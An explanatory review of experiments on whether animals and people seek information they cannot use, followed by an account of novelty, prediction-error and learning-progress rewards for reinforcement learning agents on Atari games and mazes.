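Even a perfect survey of this kind couldn't establish how many species have a curiosity drive. Any unfamiliar object could be food or a threat, so an animal may approach it to look for something useful rather than out of curiosity.

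## Experiments in which animals and people pay for information they cannot use

An experimenter can design a task in which nothing the animal learns can change what it gets. If the animal still wants the information, the information's usefulness in the task can't explain why. The experimenter can also require the animal to give something up for the information, such as part of a drink, and measure how much it will give up.

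### Puzzles and windows

Early experiments removed food as a reward but left other attractions in place. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that had to be worked in the right order. The monkeys could see from the start that it held nothing to eat. As Nagel recounts, they kept working on it until they could solve it with high accuracy, and Harlow found that they improved in the same way as animals that work for food or water. Three years later Robert Butler shut monkeys in an opaque box, where they learned to push the panel of the right colour with no reward except a short look at the laboratory outside. In a 1931 experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty put up with the pain of crossing an electrified floor to explore a new area.

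These animals weren't working for food they could see or smell, but they may not have been working for information either. Harlow's monkeys may have enjoyed moving metal parts. Butler's may have liked the light or the company, or wanted to know whether a keeper was coming. A rat that crosses a painful floor may be looking for a way out. A cleaner experiment would offer two options that differ only in how soon the animal learns something.

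### Early news about a drink

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, ran such an experiment with two rhesus macaques, using three steps in each trial.

1. Two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it.
2. A shape in the chosen colour appeared for just over two seconds. If the monkey had chosen the informative colour, a cross meant that a large drink was coming and a wave pattern meant a small one. If it had chosen the other colour, the shape was random.
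3. The monkey received either about 1 millilitre of water or 0.04 millilitres. The two sizes were equally likely whichever colour it had chosen.

After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always did.

Learning the size of the drink early could still have helped a monkey slightly, by letting it get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which another cue always revealed the size 1.5 seconds before the drink arrived. Both options now left enough time to prepare, but the monkeys still preferred to know sooner. When the researchers swapped what the colours meant, the monkeys switched their choices.

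The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as probable dopamine neurons. These cells fire a burst when a reward, or a sign of one, is better than the animal expected, and they go quiet when it is worse. Many theories treat this signal as a prediction error, the difference between what the animal expects now and what it expected a moment ago:

$$\delta = V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

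If a large drink counts as 1 and a small one as 0, the monkey should expect 0.5 before the shape appears. A cross raises this to 1, so $\delta = +0.5$, and a wave lowers it to 0, so $\delta = -0.5$. These errors average to zero, so a learner that valued only water should not prefer either colour, and its neurons should respond to both targets alike. But the neurons fired more when the informative target appeared and less when the random one did, before the monkey had learned anything about its drink. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, it was larger in the sessions when that monkey chose information most often.

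The recordings suggest that the brain values early news on the same scale as water. They don't explain why it values the news, since dopamine neurons also respond to things an animal has merely learned to associate with a reward. Recordings alone also can't establish that the signal affects choices. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, by Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), provides some evidence that it does. When they passed a weak current into the lateral habenula, a small structure that influences dopamine neurons, the monkeys' choices changed as if the current had made an offer less valuable.

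### What animals and people give up

A monkey choosing between equal drinks gives up nothing to get information, so its preference for information might be slight. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, measured the strength of this preference by varying the amount of water. Monkeys chose between gambles, some of which revealed immediately whether they had won. According to the University of Rochester, they took the informative gamble even when it offered up to 25% less water. Hayden compares it to a scratch-off lottery ticket, which reveals the result immediately but doesn't bring the money any sooner.

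Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues gave similar gambles to 565 people and four monkeys. Each offer showed four possible payouts, and its colour or texture indicated whether the player would find out early which one they would get. The researchers told the people that knowing couldn't change the payout. On average, people gave up 1 cent per trial for the information, or 17% of what a typical offer was worth. One monkey gave up juice worth 16% of a typical offer.

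All four monkeys and most of the people valued the information more when the possible payouts varied more. People paid 1.06 cents for information about uncertain payouts, but they also paid 0.72 cents for "information" about payouts that were already certain, so about two-thirds of the price had nothing to do with reducing uncertainty. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money was coming. Based on a questionnaire, the players probably had not mistaken the informative colour for the one that paid better.

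Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, found that mice, too, would give up water to learn about an uncertain reward. The mice got this information from smells.

Stagner and Zentall point out in *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons* (2010) that an animal loses no food by preferring a signal when both options are equally likely to bring food, so they made the informative option worse. It brought food on only 20% of trials, with one colour that always preceded food and another that never did. The alternative brought food on 50% of trials, but its colours did not indicate whether food was coming. Pigeons strongly preferred the informative option, although it gave them less than half as much food.

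Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik found a similar preference in starlings. Ajuwon and colleagues report that both pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields one-fifth as much reward. Rats also prefer it, but stop when choosing it greatly reduces their reward. Goldfish showed no preference, although they had learned what each option led to.

### Liking the signal or wanting to know

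These animals may choose the informative option because they have come to like a signal they associate with food, not because they want information. That option also produces a signal that no food is coming, so association explains the preference only if the food signal attracts the animals more than the no-food signal puts them off.

Suppose that a signal is worth $v^2$ to an animal when it means that food will come with probability $v$. If the true chance of food is $p$, the informative option gives a signal worth 1 with probability $p$ and a signal worth 0 otherwise, for an average of $p$. The uninformative option always gives a signal worth $p^2$. The advantage of the informative option is

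$$p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

Suppose an animal values a signal at $v^2$, where $v$ is the chance of food once the signal appears. If food comes with probability $p$, signals that reveal the outcome are worth $p - p^2$ more on average than signals that don't. This difference is 0.25 when the chance of food is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and zero when food is certain. An animal that cared only about signs of food would therefore give up the most for informative signals when the outcome was most uncertain, just as a curious animal would. Ajuwon and colleagues count the monkeys' greater interest in uncertain outcomes as evidence for a drive to reduce uncertainty, but a learned association between signals and food could produce the same pattern. A steeper rule could also explain why Stagner and Zentall's pigeons preferred an option that gave food 20% of the time, with signals that revealed the outcome, to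 one that gave food 50% of the time, with signals that didn't. If signals are worth $v^3$, the 20% option is worth 0.2 ($0.2 \times 1^3$) and the 50% option only 0.125 ($0.5^3$).

We might expect an animal that overvalued good news in this way to like risky gambles too. But Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues found that even people who avoided risk valued information more as uncertainty increased, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the association account. One monkey showed the same pattern both in sessions when it avoided risk and in sessions when it sought risk.

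Savouring is a related explanation. Someone who learns on Monday that they will get a prize on Friday can enjoy the prospect all week. If they enjoy good news more than they dread bad news, they should want to know early. In *The value of what's to come*, researchers scanned people's brains and found a signal in the prefrontal cortex that tracked the predicted pleasure of anticipation throughout the wait, separate from the ordinary expectation of a reward. Dopamine regions responded to changes in that predicted pleasure when the news arrived.

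Varying when the news comes does little to show whether animals want to know what is coming or want to savour good signs. Monkeys and starlings value news more when it comes earlier, but early news gives an animal more time to savour a reward as well as less time in doubt. A signal that announces only the absence of food is a better test, because it should interest an animal that wants to know but not one that wants to see or savour good signs. Pigeons generally don't work for such signals. Rats did prefer the informative option when no distinct signal announced food, which suggests that they want more than a good sign, although a rat could learn that the lack of a signal means food.

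News about a reward the animal can't have is also a good test, since the animal has nothing to savour. Wang and Hayden reported in 2019 that rhesus macaques would give up juice to learn the outcome of a gamble they hadn't taken. The amount they gave up rose in proportion to the information they gained, which is greatest for a 50–50 gamble (one bit) and falls to about half a bit when the odds are 90–10. This is hard to explain by association with food, but the result may not be reliable. When researchers gave people, capuchins and rhesus macaques a similar game, only the people looked at the outcomes of gambles they hadn't taken more often than chance.

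The goldfish results may also bear on the association account. Goldfish can learn that one thing predicts another, so the researchers who tested them argued that ordinary conditioning isn't always enough to produce the preference, and that species that have it may have evolved something extra. However, this could be a tendency to give good signals more weight than bad ones, rather than curiosity.

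In at least some species, animals probably seek information both because they like signs of food and because they want to know. Ajuwon and colleagues think the data from rats and monkeys allow for this, and the first motive doesn't rule out the second.

### People and unwelcome news

The two motives are easier to separate in people, who can be curious about things unconnected to any reward. In a study by Lau and colleagues, which Nagel describes, people saw a trivia question or a video of a magic trick and could accept some risk of an electric shock to get the answer. The more curious they said they were, the more risk they took. Their brains responded in the same reward areas as when hungry people gambled for a snack. Learning how a trick works doesn't signal that money or food is coming, and it leaves little to savour afterwards.

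People will also seek news that is likely to be bad. Hsee and Ruan left people alone with a box of pens, telling them they were waiting for another study. Pens with a red sticker gave a painful shock when clicked, those with a green sticker didn't, and those with a yellow sticker might or might not. In four minutes, the average person clicked about four yellow pens, fewer than two green ones and about one red one. At best, a yellow pen gave no shock, so savouring good news is a poor explanation. Boredom surely contributed, since there was little else to do, but people who only wanted variety could have alternated between red and green.

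Rats also seek information about upcoming shocks. This is a less clear case than the pens, because a signal that no shock is coming would be welcome in itself.

Some people prefer not to know, even in gambles with nothing to lose. But in the experiment by Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, people who avoided information overall generally objected to it less when it would resolve more uncertainty. So a person can want information and still refuse it for another reason, such as wanting to stay in suspense.

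### A useful rule in the wrong place

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their starlings' choices differently, by considering what a bird could do with such news in the wild. A bird that learns at once that its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for something else. Suppose a bird takes two seconds to find an item of prey and ten seconds to chase it. It catches one kind of prey only 20% of the time, but can tell immediately whether it will succeed. It spends two seconds on each failure and twelve on each success, so it averages four seconds per attempt and catches three items a minute. It catches another kind half the time, but can't tell whether it will succeed until the chase is over, so every attempt takes twelve seconds and it catches only 2.5 items a minute.

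In the laboratory, the bird can't leave after bad news, so every attempt takes twelve seconds and the informative option brings only one item a minute. On this account, a preference that gets the bird more food in nature fails to do so in the experiment.

Ajuwon and colleagues take this to mean that the preference need not reflect curiosity. But the account mainly explains why the preference evolved, and a curiosity drive could have evolved for the same reason. A starling that calculated the value of information afresh would learn that it couldn't use the signals and would stop giving up rewards for them. If it keeps choosing them, it may find them attractive whether or not they help, which is how a drive works. Rats likewise drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, because they like sweetness, and they like it because sweet things in nature usually contain energy.

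The misfiring account therefore supports the middle claim, that information-seekers have a curiosity drive, only if that drive is what misfires. A narrower rule could misfire instead. In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a starling stops attending to the task once it sees that no food is coming. If it leaves the waiting time out of its estimate, it will credit the informative option with three food items a minute instead of one. This mistake about food could explain its choice even if it didn't care about information. Offering starlings information about something other than their next meal would be one way to test this, because they would have no waiting time to leave out. The original model also didn't explain why rats stop choosing information when they must give up a lot of food for it, though later studies of pigeons extended the model to cover differences between species.

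Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka propose a more general benefit of seeking advance information. An animal learns partly from signs that a reward is coming, which let it credit an action before the reward arrives. Without informative signs, it has to wait for the outcome, and learning is slower and less reliable. They point out that standard computer models of this process depend on advance information but do not seek it, and one popular kind even avoids it. An animal that found informative signs rewarding would supply the signals its learning system needs.

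There is also some evidence that knowledge with no immediate use helps an animal later. In a 1988 study that Nagel describes, Michael Renner raised some rats in plain cages and others with wooden toys, tunnels and metal enclosures. He then chased them around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car, and only the rats raised with objects found the hidden escape route within three minutes. The richer cages may also have made those rats healthier or less fearful, so the study doesn't isolate the value of what they had learned.

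### How few animals researchers have tested

The strongest evidence for a drive to seek information in a nonhuman animal comes from rhesus macaques, and some of the main experiments used only two or four monkeys. Ajuwon and colleagues list positive results for people, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings. These are all mammals and birds, so they may not be independent cases. The preference could have evolved once, in a common ancestor, or separately in each group. The goldfish result fits either possibility, and one species can't represent all fish.

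As of their review, nobody had tried the task on an invertebrate. They suggest testing the common cuttlefish, which is strongly motivated by food and learns quickly. Cuttlefish are so distantly related to vertebrates that if they also preferred information they could not use, it would be good evidence that the preference had evolved more than once. Cuttlefish also live for only about two years, so researchers could test whether the young want information more than the old do, as we might expect if curiosity prepares an animal for later life.

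The information in these experiments is also very narrow, nearly always about the size or timing of the animal's own next reward. It usually comes less than 15 seconds before the reward. A curious animal should want to know about other things too, such as what its neighbours are doing or how its surroundings are laid out.

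## Artificial agents rewarded for novelty and prediction error

Researchers have to infer a curiosity drive in animals from behaviour, but an engineer can write one into a computer program and compare the agent with an otherwise identical agent that lacks it. Researchers built such drives because a reinforcement learning agent repeats whatever led to reward, so it learns nothing about a task until it first gets some reward by chance. If it must pick the right one of four actions ten times in a row, random choice succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it must do so twenty times in a row, random choice succeeds about once in a trillion.

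Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, became the standard test of exploration. The first level has 24 rooms, most full of deadly traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the room once every few million.

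### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward depends on how often the agent has been somewhere. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to a situation $s$, the agent's total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. The square root comes from statistics, since uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The bonus is therefore a rough measure of how much the agent still has to learn about a place. Because the agent maximises future reward, it also learns to head for places that lead to unfamiliar ones.

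Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this with pseudo-counts. Their program learns to assign a probability to each screen, based on the screens it has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the program learns from it, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the program were simply counting, $\rho$ would equal $N/n$ for some total $n$, and $\rho'$ would equal $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving these two equations for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

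$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting of a screen raises the program's estimate of its probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the estimate rises from 10% to only 10.9%, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the sighting changed the estimate by a much smaller proportion. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

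Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Within 50 million frames of play, the agent with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. Bellemare and colleagues also added the pseudo-count bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested the combination on 60 Atari games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which the algorithm failed to do clearly better than random play from 15 to 10.

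### Rewarding failed predictions

A second kind of reward depends on surprise, which Berlyne listed among the causes of curiosity. The agent predicts what will happen next and receives a reward when it is wrong. This should lead it to seek out what it does not yet understand. But an agent that tried to predict every pixel would keep watching things that are hard to predict but irrelevant, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

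*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, which is designed to filter such things out in four steps.

1. A network condenses the current screen and the next one into two short lists of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model guesses from both lists which action the agent took in between. Training improves this guess, so the features come to describe what the agent's actions affect and leave out the leaves.
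3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the squared error of that prediction.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned to find it with the module and never without. From 350 steps away, the agent without the module failed again, while the agent with it succeeded in 66% of runs, though there were only three runs. The content of the curiosity reward mattered, since agents that received random numbers in its place never reached the vest.

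An agent trained on the game Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying cut off its access to new parts of the game. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent never saw the other side, so it got no reward for coming closer to a successful jump.

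Random network distillation (RND), a method from Burda and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens without predicting the future. One network, whose connections are random and never change, turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent has visited. It does well on screens like the ones it has practised on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as the agent's reward. The numbers can be arbitrary because the error only has to show whether the agent has seen something similar before.

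Burda and colleagues tested RND on six games with rare rewards. They compared its average scores at the end of training with those of the same agent without a bonus, and with those of an agent that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
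| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (2018) gave an agent a bonus for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialized neural network. The agent scored above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge, a first for a method that neither learned from human players nor had access to the game's internal state. Training took 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at normal speed. The bonus did not improve scores on Pitfall! or Solaris.

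RND also has trouble with long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key can open only one door, and the last room is behind two of them. To reach it, the agent must save two keys by leaving easier doors shut, even though opening those doors would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys didn't make up for the lost points, so the agent finished the level only rarely.

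### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction errors can be drawn to random events that it can't learn to predict. Suppose it predicts tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many it has seen. In a room it can predict perfectly, its error is zero, so it will leave the room to watch the coin. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem because the usual example is a television showing static.

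The curiosity module's filter removes some kinds of noise. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with static, the agent with the module still found the vest every time, while one that predicted pixels did much worse. But the agent's actions had no effect on that static. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares this action to a remote control. Without the television, agents with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time, and agents with only the task reward never found it. With the television, the curious agents learned far more slowly, though some still reached the goal consistently after long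 training. The module's features keep whatever the agent's actions affect, which now included the channel.

The problem can also arise without a television. Researchers often make Atari games repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that it can't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, this made it impossible to predict whether an agent at the edge of a room would cross into the next one. The agent with the next-screen prediction bonus kept going back and forth between two rooms, which explains why it scored only 400, much less than it would have with no curiosity bonus.

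RND avoids part of the problem because its random network always gives the same output for the same screen. But each burst of static is a screen the agent has never seen, so it can still earn a bonus. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports that an RND agent got its largest bonuses from a noisy television it could watch at any time. Of the bonus methods in that comparison, only a version with a memory of past surprises did better than an agent with no intrinsic reward, and only moderately. A count-like bonus may cope better with randomness. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one such bonus did about as well as RND on the usual version of Montezuma's Revenge and better when the game repeated actions more often. The oldest remedy, from 1991, is to reward learning progress, measured by how much the prediction error falls rather than how large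 it is.

### Whether the bonuses help in most games

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The better of their two main versions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although its training did not reward points. When curious agents controlled both sides of the tennis-like game Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

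Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that a player who looks for new things also makes progress. If so, video games are an unusually favourable test of a curiosity drive, because people designed them to hold the attention of curious people. In a natural environment such as a forest, nobody places food where an animal looking for new things would find it.

The most careful comparison is *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). Earlier studies had often combined a new bonus with a better learning algorithm or more training, so nobody could tell which had raised the score. Taïga and colleagues gave one learning algorithm, Rainbow, four bonuses in turn: two kinds of pseudo-count, the curiosity module and RND. They compared each bonus with ε-greedy alone, the common method in which the agent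 acts at random a small percentage of the time.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both pseudo-count methods averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy, while the curiosity module did only slightly better than ε-greedy. On six other games, which gained a reputation for difficult exploration when learning algorithms were weaker, the bonuses made no visible difference, and on Gravitar ε-greedy was clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. The only method that clearly improved on ε-greedy overall uses no bonus and adds random noise to the agent's network.

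Engineers usually choose the strength of a bonus by trying several values on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have made the bonuses too strong for easier games. But Taïga and colleagues got much the same result after tuning two of the bonuses on five easier games. Training for five times as long didn't help on the difficult games either. The study may still underrate RND. In an earlier version of the comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's high score.

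A bonus does harm by drawing the agent away from its task. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, a familiar route earns the agent 0.05 points a step and a dead end gives nothing. If we ignore the small bonus left on the familiar route, the agent will prefer the dead end until its bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$, falls to 0.05, which takes 400 visits. In a game with 1,000 dead ends, it would waste 400,000 steps. The same trade-off appeared in the experiments in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020), where stronger bonuses improved scores in games with rare rewards but made agents "uninterested" in points in games where they were plentiful.

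### Later methods and current use

Several later methods tried to keep the benefit of a bonus without this drawback. Never Give Up, which DeepMind published in 2020, combines a long-term novelty reward with one that resets at the start of each play of a game, so the agent can again be rewarded for visiting a room it saw in earlier plays. Its successor, Agent57, learns how much weight to give novelty in each game and at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. The method in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) scored higher than humans on eight difficult games with a single, simpler novelty reward.

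Go-Explore doesn't use a novelty reward. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them by restoring a saved game, and acts at random from there. It counts how often it has chosen each place and favours those it has seldom chosen, but these counts don't affect the agent's reward. A second stage trains a network to repeat the best sequences reliably. In *First return, then explore* (2020), the method beat the average human score in all 11 games that researchers had considered difficult to explore or that earlier agents played worse than people. Taïga and colleagues credit an early version with 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about 50 times RND's average. Evolution couldn't produce this method, because animals can't restore a saved game, but it shows that a program can explore very well without a novelty reward.

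*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) describes a much simpler alternative to novelty bonuses, in which the agent occasionally chooses a random action and repeats it for a while. This takes it further than isolated random actions would. The method improved scores on games where exploration is difficult and lowered them little or not at all on the rest. Novelty bonuses often did better on the difficult games but lowered scores significantly on the others.

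Researchers are still refining these rewards. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND to make its bonus more consistent. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new bonus against RND and others on six Atari games, including Pitfall! and Private Eye, and notes that it is hard to tell exactly why an agent does well or badly in such games. Outside games, *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) uses RND to reward a molecule-designing program for trying unfamiliar molecules, and some developers have added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models.

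### How these rewards compare with animal curiosity

Animals habituate, responding less and less to something harmless that they meet repeatedly. Count bonuses and the prediction error in RND fall in much the same way. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats this as a drawback because the reward eventually disappears, leaving the agent without guidance. Pathak and colleagues observed something similar when they moved their Mario agent from the first level to the third. Before any further training, it covered an average distance of about 319. After more training on curiosity alone, it averaged only about 98, because it couldn't get past a difficult spot and everything leading up to that spot had become familiar. They call this "vaguely analogous to boredom".

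A count bonus only partly resembles animal habituation. A habituated animal usually regains some interest after a break, whereas a bonus based on a lifetime count does not recover, because the count never falls. The bonus is also highest at the first encounter, but octopuses played with Lego mainly after several days of exploring it. Nagel's proposal that curiosity is an appetite for surprise may be incomplete. An animal with only that appetite would find the static on a noisy television endlessly attractive, so one that lost interest would need something more, such as a preference for surprises it can learn from.

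The largest difference is that most of these rewards have no counterpart to neophobia, which may keep a wild orangutan from touching a harmless object for months. The bonus for novelty is always positive, so the agent is never wary of something because it is strange. It can learn to avoid danger only if danger lowers its score or limits the novelty it can find later. After collecting all the points they could reliably get, RND agents would often jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to survive, so the agent rarely experiences them.

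This recklessness comes partly from how engineers set up the training. Burda and colleagues calculated the novelty reward as if the agent's life continued after the game ended, because agents explored more rooms that way. An agent that died lost only the time it took to get back through familiar rooms, whereas death is permanent for an animal.

An engineer could add wariness to the bonus. For example, the reward could be $1/\sqrt{N} - 2/N$, where $N$ also counts sightings from a distance. It is −1 at the first sighting, reaches zero at the fourth, peaks at the sixteenth and then fades. An agent with this reward would keep away from a new object at first, approach as it became familiar and finally lose interest, which is closer to what many animals do. Such a reward can therefore express neophobia, and agents lack it because of what engineers wanted from them.

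### What a built-in drive can show about an evolved one

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) concludes that models like these have shown the key role of curiosity in making discoveries where rewards are rare or misleading. The results on Montezuma's Revenge and in the mazes support a version of this conclusion, in which rewarding novelty can help an agent succeed where it would otherwise fail, if it starts with no knowledge and would almost never find a reward by chance. Only under those conditions do the results fit the middle claim, that successful agents seek information through a drive. The same drive often lowers an agent's score where rewards are common, and where noise is common, it may leave the agent worse off than one without the drive.

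The same trade-off would apply to natural selection. If selection adjusted the strength of a novelty reward as engineers adjust $\beta$, we should expect a strong drive to explore in animals whose food is well hidden and whose young can explore safely, and little or none in animals surrounded by food or danger. This agrees with the surveys of neophilia, in which diet and safety predicted exploration better than intelligence did.

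But in these experiments, an engineer wrote the drive into the agent. They can show what the drive is good for, and so why selection might keep it once it appeared, but not that selection or training would produce it on their own. Other methods also solve the problem of rare rewards, and an agent rewarded only for success might come to use one of those instead.

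## Artificial agents rewarded for learning and compression progress

Rewards for novelty and prediction error encourage an agent to seek out what it doesn't know, even if it can't learn anything from it, so the agent can get stuck watching a television that shows random noise. An alternative is to reward learning itself. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008) takes this idea furthest in *Driven by Compression Progress*, arguing that a single reward of this kind explains curiosity, art, science and even jokes.

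### Paying for saved bits

Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes and does. Part of the agent, the compressor, looks for regularities that let it describe this history in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ uses to describe it. The old and new compressors have to describe the same history, because otherwise new observations would lengthen the description and hide the improvement.

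Suppose the agent can watch three screens. The first is always black and takes 10 bits to describe, both before and after the agent studies it. The second shows static, which takes 1,000 bits before and after because no rule makes the description shorter. The third shows an unfamiliar pattern that takes 1,000 bits at first and 200 once the agent has worked out the rule. The reward is the number of bits saved, so the agent gets 0 for each of the first two screens and 800 for the third. It gets nothing for watching the pattern again unless it finds another regularity, so it looks for something else to learn.

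Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if the observer's description of it is short, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. A beautiful tune is therefore boring if the observer is no longer finding shorter descriptions of it.

The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that reproduces the agent's history, but no general method can do this. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop and produce the right output. A practical agent instead uses a learner that improves gradually, such as a neural network that predicts the next observation.

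Better predictions give shorter descriptions, because an event takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to record if the network gave it probability $p$. A thousand yes-or-no events take 1,000 bits if the network gives each outcome a 50% chance, but about 200 bits if it gives the actual outcome an 87% chance each time.

What counts as progress depends on the learner. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but a simple statistical learner can't predict them better than chance, so it would get no more reward from them than from static. Testing a new compressor on an agent's lifetime of observations takes time, so the reward may come long after the action that earned it. This delay makes it harder for the agent to learn which actions to repeat.

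Schmidhuber acknowledges that a sufficiently general learner would discover where curiosity is useful. But this could take a huge amount of computation, so he recommends building the drive in when computing power is limited and rewards are rare. Animals face the same limits, so his reasoning also supports the middle claim, that successful agents seek information through a drive. The argument depends on the assumption that explaining the past better can only help. Schmidhuber explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity is harmful, which is a large omission for animals, since they can die while exploring.

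### Learning progress, information gain and empowerment

Developmental roboticists, who build robots that acquire skills in stages as children do, often use a cheaper reward called learning progress. The robot keeps track of its recent errors on each activity $i$ and compares them with its earlier ones:

$$LP_i = \bar e_i^{\,\text{earlier}} - \bar e_i^{\,\text{recent}}$$

A reward for learning progress makes an agent practise whatever it is improving at fastest. Suppose a robot's error rate has fallen from 60% to 40% for grasping, but stayed at 5% for rolling forward and 50% for guessing which way a passer-by will turn. The robot will practise grasping until it stops improving. Oudeyer, Lopes and colleagues report that robots with rewards of this general kind can choose their own goals and organise their own curriculum. The robots' skills develop in stages that share some basic properties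 with human development, for example in learning to vocalise and use tools.

Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual formula may not be the best and that the reward should depend on the size of the change, whatever its direction. This makes sense if the world can change, because when a familiar activity starts to go wrong, that formula gives a negative reward even though the robot now has something new to learn.

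Expected information gain measures learning by changes in belief. If $\theta$ stands for the facts the agent is unsure of, $o$ for what it might observe and $H$ for uncertainty in bits, then

$$IG = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta \mid o)\big]$$

An agent rewarded for expected information gain chooses the observation that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. It gains no information from tossing a coin it knows is fair, however unpredictable the tosses are. If a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the first toss provides one bit and later tosses provide nothing. Unlike the value of information, this reward doesn't depend on whether the answer could improve a decision, so the agent will investigate useless facts too.

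Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's action $A$ can carry about the next state $S'$, starting from state $s$:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, maximized over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent rewarded for empowerment goes where its actions have many different and predictable effects. On a grid, an agent that can move in four directions has an empowerment of 2 bits in an open square. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it in place, its empowerment is about 1.6 bits.

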